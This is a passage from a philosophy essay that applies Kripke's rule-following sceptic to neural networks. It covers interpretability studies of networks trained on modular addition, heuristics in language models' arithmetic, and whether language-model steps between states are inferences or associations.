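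However, a sense of appropriateness that doesn't refer to any rule may not pick out one rule. Ana has taken only finitely many answers to be appropriate, and she has never considered the enormous numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that a pattern of primitive oughts fits more than one interpretation, just as a pattern of behaviour does. A language model can also grade its own answer, and might output "correct" after "125" with high probability. But that is another statistical disposition, and it would count as taking the answer to be appropriate only if such dispositions can amount to a normative attitude. Ginsborg denies that purely dispositional or physical terms can capture the attitude she has in mind.

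### Kripke's appeal to a community

Kripke rejects the conclusion that nobody means anything by their words, calling it "insane and intolerable". But he concedes to the sceptic that no fact about Ana of the kind sought makes it true that she means addition. His "sceptical solution" is to ask instead when people are entitled to say that she does, and what use it is to say so. They are entitled to say it when her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and when her wrong answers look like slips in a procedure they share. This is useful to know about a grocer when buying five apples. The community's agreement bears on whether Ana counts as adding, but Kripke denies that it makes 125 the sum of 68 and 57 by majority vote, since the sum is a matter of arithmetic.

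By this test, it matters which answers make up the statistical system's other 3 per cent. If they are mostly 115, they look like the answers we give when we forget to carry the 1. If they are mostly 5, they are bizarre, and people might hesitate to say the system was adding. Neither the simple dispositional view nor the rule of the most likely answer draws this distinction.

Wright (1984) doubts that a community can fix a standard any better than a single speaker can. A community also has a finite history and finite dispositions, and its members could all be inclined to make the same mistakes. If nothing about Ana fixes a standard for every future case, adding more people like her seems unlikely to fix one. But Wright allows that agreement can support a thinner notion of correctness, which is all Kripke's solution needs.

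Another objection is that the solution relies on the facts about meaning that it gives up. The sentence "Ana means addition" must itself have correct and incorrect uses. Suppose the rule is to say it when Ana's answers match ours. If the sceptic is right, nothing makes this the rule instead of one that agrees with it until 2030 and then requires the opposite. George Wilson answers on Kripke's behalf that the sceptic's argument undermines only one view of meaning, on which speakers choose a standard in advance and attach it to a word. There could then still be facts about meaning, settled gradually as people go on using their words. Alexander Miller replies that the sceptic can challenge those facts as well.

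### Correcting a machine

Some philosophers hold that following a rule depends on a community, and conclude that machines cannot do it. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that a machine can produce sequences that match arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. He finds three asymmetries between people and language models. Only people enforce standards of correctness, only people are accountable for what happens, and a model's output has no standing unless people take it up. A model's answer can therefore be wrong without being the model's own mistake, since the model never made a commitment that it failed to keep. Fenoglio thinks no behaviour, however capable, could change this, although he leaves open whether future institutions might give machines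 a place in the practice.

People often correct language models. Training programs penalise wrong answers, human raters mark responses as better or worse, and users point out mistakes. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, grants that feedback during training involves some correction, but he does not think it is enough. When adults correct a child, they treat her as having committed herself to something and as answerable for it. Training a model, in his view, only adjusts it to reproduce statistical patterns.

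Correction alone can't be enough, because a proofreader can correct the printed table, which follows no rule. But unlike the table, a model corrected on some sums may also change its answers to sums it hasn't been shown. Children are also corrected long before anyone could seriously hold them to account, and they become answerable partly because adults treat them as if they already were. So Sambrotta needs to say what a child brings to this process that a model lacks. If it is being ready to change answers when others object, a model has some of it. If it is the ability to bear the consequences of a broken commitment, most people would agree that current models lack it, but it is less clear why adding should require it.

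Kripke's argument supports Fenoglio's position less than Fenoglio suggests. Fenoglio cites it to show that no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as a correct continuation, but if it shows this at all, it shows the same for an isolated person. Kripke instead offers a test of agreement with a community in enough cases, which a machine could pass. To exclude machines however well they perform, Fenoglio relies on Robert Brandom's theory that meaning depends on people keeping track of each other's commitments and entitlements. Someone who rejects that theory can accept everything Kripke says about communities and still count a machine as adding.

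Barman and colleagues make the more limited point that a practice of correction continues to hold a speaker to a rule, while a model under test is compared with a benchmark, a fixed record of judgements about particular cases. They add that a practice can determine which continuation is correct without explaining the ability that produces it. The contrast is weaker outside tests, where a user can object to an answer and the model can revise it. But the correction lasts only as long as it remains in the prompt, unless developers later use it to change the weights.

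### The state of the dispute

The November 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry still describes no agreed answer to the sceptic. It presents reductive dispositionalism as the most widely discussed attempt to find the fact he asks for, but one that faces very serious obstacles. Many philosophers have turned to the view that facts about meaning are real but not reducible to anything else, a view Kripke had dismissed as desperate. They disagree about how much more there is to say about these facts. Claudine Verheggen, for example, argues that nobody could have standards of correctness without having interacted with another person and a shared world.

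Boghossian argues from the finiteness of dispositions to a stronger conclusion, that if there is a definite fact about whether Ana means plus or quus, facts that do not involve meaning cannot settle it. If he is right, even a complete list of a language model's weights and probabilities would not settle which rule it follows, if it follows one. Dispositionalists reject Boghossian's inference, and Warren and Jackman try to show where it fails.

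Kripke also considered whether a person might be like a machine whose workings embody addition. He answered that real machines are finite and can break down. To call a slipped gear or a melted wire a malfunction, we have to know what the designer intended the machine to do. Nobody designed the procedure a trained network uses to add, so there is no such intention to consult. But researchers can analyze a small network and find out how it arrives at its answers.

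## A network trained on modular addition: whether its workings fix a rule

Six hours after 8 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so on a 12-hour dial 8 + 6 = 2. Modular addition works this way on a dial with any number of hours, and the number of hours is the modulus. To add two numbers modulo 12, you add them as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by 12. Mathematicians put 0 at the top of the dial instead of 12, so 9 + 3 = 0.

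The task is finite, which removes one of Kripke's difficulties. Ana will never get through all possible sums, but a dial with 113 hours has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums, and a computer can give a network all of them.

### From memorised answers to a method

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on part of such a table and tested them on the rest. Some networks memorised the training entries while doing no better than chance on the others, then much later in training got the others right too. Researchers call this late generalisation "grokking".

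Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 sums. Each number was a separate symbol, and nothing about the symbol for 8 indicated that it comes after 7. The network soon answered every training sum correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent.

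Before it generalised, the network was a real version of Kripke's quus case. It gave the right answer for every sum in its training and usually a wrong one for the others. Later the same network, with the same training sums, computed modular addition. Weight decay brought about this change, known as grokking. It is a part of the training program that keeps shrinking the weights towards zero, which works against memorising thousands of separate answers. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking when they trained without weight decay or any similar pressure.

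The network changed more gradually than its accuracy did. It developed a general method while it still contained the memorised answers, and its accuracy rose sharply only when weight decay removed them. So for part of its training, the network contained both something like the printed table and something like the short program, and there may be no fact about which it was using.

### Adding angles

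The method Nanda and colleagues found is like adding angles on a clock face. On a 12-hour dial each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Adding these gives 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

The network works with coordinates instead of angles. If we measure a point's height above the centre by the cosine of its angle, and its distance to the right by the sine, then 8 is at (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 is at (−1, 0). Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the combined angle:

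cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and this point. The score is 1 for the answer 2, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, on the opposite side. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

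With 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only about 3° apart, so an answer one hour out scores 0.998 and is hard to tell from the right one. The network therefore uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On a circle of frequency *k*, each number is *k* steps further round than the one before. At frequency 52, neighbouring numbers are about 166° apart, and an answer one hour out scores −0.97. When the network adds up the scores from all five circles, the right answer scores well above the others.

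Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The inputs did not specify the order of the numbers, but training arranged them in circles, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that report the same arrangement. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the conversion of numbers into rotations as the principle the network learned.

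### Averaging positions

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this the clock method and reported another. They trained networks on addition modulo 59. A standard transformer learns how much to draw on each position in its input, but in some of their networks they fixed these proportions in advance.

The pizza method takes the average of the two positions. On a 12-hour dial, the point halfway between 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies in the direction 210° at a distance of 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60°, so the answer is again 2. The numbers 11 and 3 also add up to 2, and their midpoint lies in the direction 30° at a distance of 0.5. Doubling 30° gives 60° too. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 2 lies on the line through 30° and 210°, and the lines for the different answers divide the disc like cuts through a pizza.

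This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 8 and 2 is the centre, which has no direction to double, and 9 and 3 have the same midpoint even though 8 + 2 = 10 and 9 + 3 = 0. A 59-hour dial has no exact opposites, but 0 and 29 come close, with a midpoint only 0.03 from the centre. Other frequencies make up for this. At frequency 2, 0 and 29 almost coincide, so their midpoint is near the rim and has a clear direction. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4 per cent, while a clock network with three circles still got everything right.

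The methods also need different operations. The clock method multiplies one number's coordinates by the other's, whereas the pizza method needs only averages and absolute values, which a network's simple units can easily compute.

We can tell which method a network uses from its scores, though not from its answers. In the pizza method the right answer gets a lower score the further apart the two numbers are, while in the clock method the distance does not affect the score. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called distance irrelevance. They group all pairs with the same difference, calculate how much the right answer's score varies within each group, and divide the average by the variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the distance between the numbers almost entirely determines the score. Their pizza network had a value of 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. They also compared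 how the scores respond to small shifts in each number's position. The two responses matched almost perfectly in the pizza network (99 per cent) but not in the clock network (33 per cent).

### What the complete table leaves open

Checking all 12,769 sums shows which function a network computes on those inputs, but not which method it uses. The clock and pizza networks, like the two programs for modus ponens, produce the same outputs by different procedures, but no programmer chose the networks' procedures.

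The network's workings don't settle what its symbols stand for either. Suppose that on the 12-hour dial each symbol *n* stands for the remainder of 2ⁿ after division by 13. Then "8" stands for 9, because 2⁸ is 256, and "6" stands for 12, because 2⁶ is 64. The product of 9 and 12 is 108, which leaves a remainder of 4, and "2" stands for 4, just as 8 + 6 = 2 on the dial. The same holds for every entry in the addition table, so it is also a multiplication table. A 113-hour dial has a similar reading, with powers of 4 and division by 227. The inner workings don't clearly favour addition, since *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes the clock method itself as multiplying matrices, grids of numbers that represent rotations. The researchers who trained the network use "8" for 8, and that may be enough to fix what the symbol stands for. If so, its meaning comes from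 their use and not from the network's answers.

The table also doesn't show which answers are errors. Suppose a network gets every sum right except 68 + 57, for which it outputs 5 instead of 12. People who wanted a table with exactly this exception could have trained a network for it and ended up with the same weights, so the weights don't settle whether the 5 is an error. Kripke's objection about mistakes therefore still applies even when his objection about finiteness doesn't.

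Barman and colleagues expect a model that has acquired the rule of addition to extend it to longer numbers, but this network has no symbols for numbers beyond 112. Chughtai and colleagues found that a similar network stores the positions of its inputs as a look-up table. If this network does too, it combines a short table of positions with a general method for using them, and nothing in it determines what position a new symbol would have.

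### Many readings of one small network

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, argue that researchers who want to know how a system gets its results should intervene on its parts. Finding information inside a network is not enough, because the network may not use it. They offer the comparison of throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

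Interventions can still support more than one account of how a network works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. XOR can be computed from simpler steps in many ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the second is 1 and the first is 0.

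To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers map each step of the algorithm to some of the network's units. They then set those units to the activity they would have for a different input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A mapping is perfect if it passes every test. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on a network that computes XOR and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR without the rest. On average, each part could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways.

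Some differences between descriptions are harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that if you change the coordinates of an inner variable and adjust the next step to match, the new description is just as faithful. Measuring the angles on a dial from 3 o'clock instead of 12 is such a change. But Méloux and colleagues did not count descriptions that merely swap 0 and 1, and their two algorithms have different intermediate steps.

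The problem got worse in larger networks. As the number of units per layer rose from two to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, though only up to about four gates. These networks and their tasks are simple, and larger networks might be less ambiguous, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who expects this to explain why.

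### One method or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza are versions of the same abstract algorithm. It approximates the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 + 6 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4, and 2 is the only hour on a 12-hour dial that does the same. In the networks, each unit responds to a group of answers that lie close together on one of the circles, and the groups for different circles overlap at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues compare the two methods to programs that carry out the same search but store their lists differently.

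In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. If the networks used the clock method, the signals entering the units of the first layer after the attention step should place each pair of numbers on the rim of a circle. The signals filled a disc in both networks, as the pizza method predicts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They also found that neither of the 2023 measures always separates the two designs. The measures seem to track how closely the units' responses to the two numbers line up, which is a matter of degree.

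Networks that received the two numbers side by side, rather than combined, produced a doughnut-shaped surface instead. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same algorithm, because flattening the doughnut in the right way gives the disc. On their view, all these networks carry out the same geometrical mapping, from pairs of positions to a position on a circle, in different ways.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training procedure affects what a network learns. Under four of the procedures, networks only memorised the training examples. All the others led to the same method based on frequencies, but the number of units that carried it out varied. About 154 of the 256 units in the first layer did so under a standard procedure, compared with 254 when each unit received a training signal of equal strength. The networks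 with fewer active units later learned subtraction in 640 passes on average, against 1,540 for the others, largely because they had spare units available for the new task. So networks that add by the same method can still have quite different dispositions to learn.

Sager and colleagues conclude that none of their networks uses the pizza method, because distance irrelevance was at least 0.976 in all of them. This need not contradict the 2025 work, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found high values in networks that, like these, receive the two numbers side by side. They explain those values by the doughnut. The researchers agree on most of the facts about these networks but count methods differently. There are several methods if a method is a particular sequence of operations, but only one if it is the broader strategy of placing numbers on circles and combining the evidence from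 them. At a finer level of detail, Chughtai and colleagues found that the circuits a network learns, and the order in which they develop, vary from one training run to the next.

### Partial rules in language models

In a later review of his forum post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda says the work showed that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He also says that people often overrate the work, and that the small model and clean task made this case unusually easy. Language models, by contrast, learn arithmetic from ordinary text while learning many other things.

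In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models released between 2021 and 2024, the largest with 70 billion parameters. For example, they ran a model on the prompt "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activity with its activity on "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose. The components that mattered accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on such prompts. In the later layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for correct answers.

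Most of these units turned out to do something simple. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a pattern in just one of the two numbers. Many units each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they put it ahead, though no single unit picks it out. Nikankin and colleagues could classify 91 per cent of the most important units in this way. They conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising the sums or using a general algorithm.

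Other researchers disagree. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides the field into those who find heuristics and those who find algorithms. Among the latter, Kantamneni and Tegmark report that language models place numbers on a helix, which winds round like a dial, and add by combining the helices for the two numbers. *Close enough?* (2026) describes another study in which some parts of a model estimate the size of the answer and others work out remainders. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such wave-like features are important but regard them as one part of a more complicated mechanism. Newer models may add differently from those studied.

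The contrast between an algorithm and a bag of heuristics is less sharp than it sounds. On McCracken and colleagues' account, the units of a modular addition network also narrow down the answer piece by piece, but one formula describes what they all do and why their groups overlap at the right answer for every pair of inputs. The units in the language models have no known formula of this kind, so a researcher can only list them and report that together they usually work. This difference matters if, as the philosopher Martin Davies holds, tacit knowledge of a rule requires a single internal cause behind all the transitions that the rule describes.

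### Whether the mechanism answers Kripke

Some researchers think a network's workings do determine what it is doing. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that networks contain implicit explanations, which people can extract and understand. If a network contains a single explanation of its own answers, that could be the fact Kripke's sceptic asks for.

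The study by Sager and colleagues provides some unexpected support. Their networks with equalised training signals got about 2.4 per cent of the unseen sums wrong. But when the researchers fitted the clock formula to the scores of such networks, using only the training sums, the formula gave the right answer to every unseen sum. We can naturally describe these networks as having a method that yields the right answers and something else in them that occasionally interferes with it. This description distinguishes a rule from a slip, which dispositions alone did not seem to do, without appealing to a designer's intention.

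However, the formula accounts for only 42 per cent of the variation in those networks' scores, and their answers depend on all of that variation. We need a reason to call the 42 per cent the method and the other 58 per cent interference. The obvious reasons are that the formula is simple and that it gives the answers we count as correct. Relying on correctness would assume the standard that the mechanism was supposed to supply, as happened with the votes of the system that answers 125 with a probability of 0.97. If we rely on simplicity, we are back to Lewis's idea that some functions are more natural than others. The case for calling the formula the method is stronger for the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, where a formula of the same kind accounts for 95 per cent of the variation.

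The sceptic can ask the same question about the network's inner workings that he asked about Ana's counting. A unit's activity is a number, and it represents part of an angle only under a mapping that a researcher has chosen. The sceptic can't appeal to untested cases, because there are only 12,769 inputs and a computer can record every inner state and every answer. But he could point to the XOR network, where rival algorithms passed all the tests.

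One reply is that the tests were too lenient. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states, including those in parts it would otherwise leave out. They doubt that simplicity would be enough to choose between the candidates, because rejecting an entirely different algorithm for having one more step seems arbitrary. They also consider the view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

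*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) is close to that view. It accepts a permissive account of when a network implements an algorithm, and adds that good explanations depend on the audience's interests and background knowledge. This is a sensible view of explanation, but it gives up the claim that the mechanism resolves Kripke's challenge. If a network implements several algorithms, and our interests determine which one we mention, then its workings do not determine which rule it follows.

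Kripke's question also arises about a network's internal workings, but it is narrower there. Examining those workings distinguishes a network that has memorised its answers from one that has a general method, even when the two agree on every sum in the training set. It can also show that a language model combines many partial rules where we might expect one. Neither result depends on choosing between the clock and pizza algorithms. It remains uncertain how finely to describe the method and which departures from it to count as mistakes, and the evidence so far does not remove the need for a standard from outside the network to decide these questions.

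Even if researchers agreed on a single description of the network's workings, this would show only that the network is guided by a rule, as the short program is. It would not show that the network accepts the rule, unless having the right sort of mechanism is enough for acceptance.

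## Thoughts that set off other thoughts: inference and association

When someone mentions a lawyer, the word "unscrupulous" may come to mind, even for a listener who trusts every lawyer she knows. In an association like this, one thought brings up another without any rule or support relation playing a part. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) use this pair of words in *How LLMs Might Think* and assume that linking two concepts is different from applying one to the other, so the listener has not thought that lawyers are unscrupulous.

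Boghossian's depressed man links whole thoughts in this way when he goes from thinking of his own fun to thinking of the world's suffering. The student in the rain also goes straight from some thoughts to another. The taking condition would separate the two cases, but it faces regresses. Without it, the difference must lie in how the earlier thoughts cause the later one.

### The right cause by the wrong route

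In 1973 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a similar difficulty about action. A climber is holding her partner on a rope and badly wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. She realizes that she could do this by letting go, and the thought so unnerves her that her grip loosens. Her desire and belief cause her hand to open and give her a reason to open it, but she does not let go for that reason. Bill Brewer uses the case to show that explaining an action by someone's reasons requires more than the two obvious conditions, that her attitudes cause the action and that they would make it intelligible as rational. She must also act *for* the reason they give her.

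The same thing can happen with beliefs. Suppose Tomas believes that it rained in the night and that if it rained, the streets are wet. He once broke an ankle on a wet street, and thinking about rain and streets together now frightens him. Whenever he is frightened, he becomes convinced that the streets outside are wet. His two beliefs therefore cause a third that follows from them, but he has not inferred it. If his second belief had been that the council closes the streets when it rains, he would have become just as frightened and just as sure that the streets were wet.

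Smithies holds that inference requires only the right kind of causal dependence between a person's representations of the premises and of the conclusion. This may be true, but it doesn't specify which kind is right, so we can apply it only if we can already recognise an inference. Requiring a direct cause would rule out Tomas's case but not the depressed man's, and requiring a regular connection would rule out neither, since Tomas's fright may come every time. A more promising clue is that Tomas's conclusion stays the same when his second premise changes from "wet" to "closed".

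### Bare inferential transitions

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, build a theory on this kind of sensitivity to what the premises are. They call the minimal form of inference a bare inferential transition. A step from thought A to thought B is one if and only if:

1. A and B are discursive, meaning that they have parts in a definite structure, as sentences do.
2. The architecture of the mind has a rule built into it, and A fits the "if" part of the rule, and B the "then" part, because of how A and B are structured.
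3. No intervening factor is responsible for the step.

The sentence "Bananas are often yellow" divides correctly into "bananas", "are" and "often yellow", but not into "bana" and "nas a". A picture of a yellow banana has no correct division, because wherever you cut it, each piece still shows part of the scene. A picture therefore lacks the structure that the first condition requires.

To illustrate the second condition, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a mind with the rule "If X is an AN, then X is an N", where A is an adjective and N a noun. When this mind thinks that Bertha is a brown cow, it goes on to think that Bertha is a cow. The rule would also work for a red barn, since it depends only on structure and on logical words such as "if" and "not". A mind could also have a built-in routine that went from "It is raining" to "The streets are wet". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would not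 call this an inference, because the rule applies to only one subject matter, but it need not be an association either.

The theory classifies both troublesome cases correctly. Tomas's fright is an intervening factor, so his case fails the third condition. The depressed man's case fails the second, because no formal rule leads from the thought that he is having fun to the thought that the world is suffering. Carroll's regress doesn't arise either, because the mind doesn't need to represent a rule that is built into it.

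People seem to infer directly that an apple is coloured from the fact that it is red, but this step has only the form "X is Y, so X is Z", which would permit any conclusion about the apple. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that the step is an inference only if the person also has the thought that if something is red, it is coloured. Otherwise it is an association, perhaps left behind by earlier inferences, that still feels like inferring.

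They cite experiments to show that people make structured inferences without noticing. Reverberi and colleagues (2012) showed participants a sentence of the form "If *p*, then *q*" for two and a half seconds, and then "*p*" for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images so that participants were not aware of it. This made "*q*" easier to process. A hidden "*q*" did not have the same effect on "*p*", although the conditional had brought both to mind. An association that worked equally in both directions could not explain this difference. But Gottlieb and colleagues point out that associations can be stronger in one direction. For example, "mango" brings up "fruit" more often than the reverse. Reading the conditional might have created a one-way association.

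A second example is harder to explain by association. Marcus goes through a humiliating initiation to join a fraternity and ends up liking it more than Trevor likes a similar one he joined without an initiation. If Marcus only associated the fraternity with his suffering, he should like it less. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that he reasons unconsciously that he is not stupid, that only a stupid person would go through this for a mediocre group, and that the group must therefore be excellent. Consistent with this, people with a low opinion of themselves, who lack the first premise, do not come to think better of something by suffering for it.

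### Built-in rules and dispositions

A mind has a rule built in if, other things being equal, any thought it has that fits the rule's "if" part is followed by one that fits the "then" part. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum deny that this is a disposition, though it sounds like one. The rule describes what the mind would do if it made no performance errors. A performance error, in their sense, happens when another system interrupts the normal working of this one, or when something goes wrong at a lower level, such as in the neurons.

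A badly distracted person might draw only a small share of the inferences that modus ponens allows and still have the rule built into her mind. Another person's thoughts might conform to modus ponens because years of repetition had linked them, without the rule being built in. Being disposed to conform to a rule is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having it built in.

This helps with some of the strange rules that a follower of Kripke might propose. Suppose a blow to the head makes someone conclude from modus ponens premises that Bob Dylan is Jesus. A sceptic could suggest that her rule was always "use modus ponens, except after such a blow, when you conclude that Bob Dylan is Jesus". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the blow acts on her neurons, a level below her psychology, so the odd conclusion is an error and not part of her rule.

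The reply does not work against the rule that departs from modus ponens only when the premises contain more than a million words. Nobody could hold such premises in mind, so Kripke's objection to imagining people with different brains applies. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that it may be somewhat indeterminate which rules a mind contains. They set the sceptic aside because psychology needs an account of fast, unconscious reasoning in any case.

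The theory also does not automatically settle the case of the system that answers 125 with a probability of 0.97. The other 3 per cent of answers would be errors if they came from an interruption or a fault. But a language model can give some probability to other answers while working normally, and then we need another reason to call them mistakes.

### Endorsing a step

A logician could become convinced that modus ponens is invalid even though her mind still has the rule built in. When she thinks that apples are red, and that if something is red it is coloured, she would find herself thinking that apples are coloured. She would accept both premises and the conclusion but reject the step between them. Most people would also accept the step, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call inferences of that kind "rich inferential transitions".

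A transition is rich when the thinker is disposed to endorse it by forming a thought such as "Apples are red, *therefore* they are coloured". Someone could accept the thought "If apples are red, they are coloured" while believing that all apples are green, but the "therefore" thought commits the thinker to both claims and presents the first as supporting the second. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum regard this as an explicit form of what Boghossian calls taking. They think a bare transition already involves an implicit form of taking, because the rule itself produces the conclusion, but they are unsure whether that amounts to following the rule in a full sense.

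The logician makes an inference that she judges to be bad, which Hlobil considers impossible or seriously irrational. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory clearly allows such an inference. It doesn't explain why making one would be irrational, and they intend to describe how inference works, not what makes it justified. In the terms used here, a bare transition shows that a rule guides the thinker. Her readiness to say "therefore" comes closer to acceptance, but it is still a disposition, and a person might have it without regarding breaking the rule as her own mistake.

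### Bananas, bells and lutefisk

We can't look inside a mind for built-in rules, but we can try to change how its thoughts lead to one another. If you learn that bananas are really red and that every yellow one you have seen was part of a prank, you will stop concluding that something is yellow because it is a banana. But if an experiment has taught you to think of the sun exploding whenever you think of the American president, learning that the two are unrelated will not break the link.

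According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, only conditioning changes associations, whereas inferences also respond to reasons. In extinction, one member of an associated pair appears repeatedly without the other. For example, a dog that salivates at a bell because food has always followed it gradually stops if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value to something, as when a collar shocks a dog each time it tries to leave the yard, until it no longer tries.

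Gottlieb and colleagues quote an example of Mandelbaum's about lutefisk, a Nordic dish of dried fish soaked in lye. You eat some and vomit, and from then on the smell makes you feel sick. Later you discover that someone had poisoned your portion, but the smell still makes you feel sick. If you had instead concluded that lutefisk is bad for you, the news about the poison would have given you a reason to drop that conclusion. The example is slightly awkward because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum list taste aversions among the first counterexamples to associationist psychology, so the dog and the bell illustrate the test better.

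### Whether language models think

Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think* that ChatGPT does not think even by association, although one might expect a language model to be a good example of association because it learns from text which words tend to follow which. Their first premise is that if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, because thinkers are rational by nature. Their second is that if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. It follows from these premises that ChatGPT does not think.

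Gottlieb and colleagues explain that "rational" here means that most of a thinker's inferences are correct, in that the premises entail or confirm the conclusions. Stoljar and Zhang think ChatGPT would fail this standard because its premises would always be about statistical patterns in words, while its conclusions would be about the world. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly argues that any implicit beliefs models have are about correlations between tokens, since models learn from start to finish to predict tokens.

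This comes close to the redescription fallacy, because what a system learned by predicting may be about more than predictions. Statistics about words can also be evidence about the world. If thousands of independent writers say that Paris is in France, that is a good reason to believe it.

Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the other premise. They argue that a teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework still counts it as an inference, so a system that reasons badly still reasons, and therefore thinks. This is right about single inferences, but it does not show that a thinker could reason badly all the time. Someone who made only illegal moves would not be playing chess, even though a chess player can make an illegal move.

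A better objection to the premise is that Stoljar and Zhang defend it only for someone who never responds correctly to the evidence, while their definition counts a thinker as rational only if most of its inferences are correct. Someone who gets two inferences in five right is not rational by this definition, yet nothing in their defence suggests that she doesn't think. Gottlieb and colleagues also raise the possibility of a mind that makes no inferences and only associates. Its thoughts would be neither rational nor irrational, but we do call association thinking, as when "unscrupulous" makes someone think of lawyers.

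They believe that language models, if these think at all, are probably like this. They assume for the sake of argument that models have mental states about the world, and ask how one such state leads to another.

### Four ways to change a model

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a step between thoughts is probably an association if only extinction or counterconditioning, not reasons, can directly change it. They then consider four ways people change what a language model does.

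A model trained only on the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would learn to follow "sleep" with "furiously". If its developers then trained it on all of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", the probability of "furiously" would gradually fall and the model would begin to output something like "peacefully" instead. Gottlieb and colleagues consider this a clear case of extinction, since "sleep" has appeared many times without "furiously".

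Developers can also fine-tune the model on people's ratings of its responses. A model that has read many internet forums may answer a user with "That's a stupid question". Raters give such answers low scores, and training adjusts the weights until the model stops producing them. Gottlieb and colleagues classify this as counterconditioning because a low score discourages a kind of behaviour, as the shock from the collar does, without supposing that the score feels unpleasant to the model.

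The third way is to change a setting such as temperature, which doesn't target any particular step. Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to using electrodes to make you think of food whenever you try to solve an equation. The electrodes would disrupt inferences and associations alike, so we couldn't tell from their success which you had been making.

That comparison also raises a doubt about training, which adjusts the weights whatever process in the network produced the answer. If a network contained a working mechanism for modus ponens, enough training on fallacies would presumably destroy it. Gottlieb and colleagues reply in effect that training is direct, because the model receives a low score for the very output that developers want to change. But electrodes that rewired someone's brain after each wrong answer would also be direct in this sense, and they would change inferences as well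 as associations. The fact that training can change a model is therefore little evidence that the model only associates, and the argument needs the further claim that reasons cannot change it.

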